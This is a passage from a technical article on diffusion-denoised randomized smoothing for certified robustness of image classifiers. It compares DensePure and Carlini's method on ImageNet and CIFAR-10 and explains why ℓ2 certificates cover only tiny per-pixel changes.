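with σ measured on the diffusion model's pixel scale of −1 to 1. A σ of 0.25 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.5 here, so ᾱₜ is 0.8. They multiply the noisy image by √ᾱₜ, have the model estimate the clean image in a single step, and classify the estimate. The noise at this setting is about 64 per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with DiffPure's 41 on CIFAR-10.

Running the full random denoising process instead made the classifier less accurate, because the model filled in convincing details that belonged to something else. A denoiser can therefore produce blurry images and still work well for this purpose. Diffusion models still beat denoisers trained on only one noise level. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier correctly labeled 72.3% of images denoised by a standard diffusion model and 60.1% of images denoised by a model trained only on that amount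 of noise.

DensePure, from Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, goes back to random denoising but takes a vote to cancel out the invented details. For each noisy copy, it runs a ten-step denoising process 40 times and uses the most common label. They showed that an ideal denoiser, given an attacked image x_a, returns an image x with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / 2σ²)

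where p(x) is how common the image is in the data. The denoiser thus favors images that are both realistic and close to the input. If most such images belong to the right class, the vote is likely to be right. The guarantee itself still comes from Cohen's theorem, which allows the classifier inside the smoothing procedure to be random.

### Certified accuracy

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each entry uses the noise level that works best at that radius.

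| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Carlini's method, rerun for DensePure | DensePure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 33% | 71.1% | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 14% | 54.3% | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | – | 29.5% | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| 3.0 | 12% | – | 13.1% | 19.0% | 25.8% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison of the diffusion methods because they come from the same study. Diffusion models don't account for all of the improvement over earlier work, since the newer systems also used a much larger classifier trained on more images.

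No single system achieves all the figures in a column, because the owner has to choose the amount of noise, σ, in advance. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, they certified 42.0% at 1.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5, and clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 60.0%.

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, a smoothed classifier built from unmodified networks had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, and briefly retraining the classifier on denoised images raised this to 65.5%. DensePure certified 64.6%. DiffPure kept 70% to 78% accuracy under the strongest attacks reported at this radius, but a better attack could lower that figure. No attack within the radius can bring a smoothed classifier below its certified accuracy, apart from the small allowance for sampling error.

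The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and processed 825 per second, so each certificate took about two minutes. On ImageNet they used 10,000 copies, which at their reported 1.5 seconds each would take more than four hours. DensePure calls the denoiser 400 times for each copy, which would mean four million calls per image with 10,000 copies. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the heavy computation and report that ten votes of two steps each still give useful results.

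Three papers from 2025 build on the same method. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* lets each denoising step depend on the results of earlier ones. Its guarantee uses tools from differential privacy, which limit how much a small change to the input can affect random outputs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the natural ones the classifier learned from. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* also uses diffusion denoising, and aims to avoid using one fixed noise level for every image.

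### About two steps per pixel

A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 sounds substantial, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the attacker changes each by ε, the total length is ε · √3072, or about 55ε. Keeping this below 0.5 requires

ε < 0.5 / 55.4 ≈ 0.009 ≈ 2.3/255

On CIFAR-10, a certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers all changes of up to about 2/255 per value, while the customary budget is 8/255. Covering that budget would take a radius of 1.74, and even at 1.0, Carlini and colleagues certified at most 36.4% of images. ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels have 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only 0.33/255 in every value, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

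A different kind of noise is unlikely to fix this. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that the noise variance must grow in proportion to the number of pixel values if smoothing is to guarantee ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier. Doubling an image's width and height therefore requires doubling the noise's standard deviation. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that, among methods that add independent noise to each value, Gaussian noise gives a guarantee that scales with image size nearly as well as possible.

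Blum and colleagues concluded that the noise would eventually drown out the image, but this may be too pessimistic for photographs. As Cohen and colleagues pointed out, larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of two by two pixels halves the noise, which would cancel out the extra noise that larger images need if the class is still recognizable at the lower resolution. But this only makes a large image as easy to certify as a small one, and certificates at 8/255 are already hard to get on small images. These results also apply only to guarantees based on the votes alone. They don't rule out a proof that uses more information about the classifier, or show that an attack just outside the certified radius would succeed.
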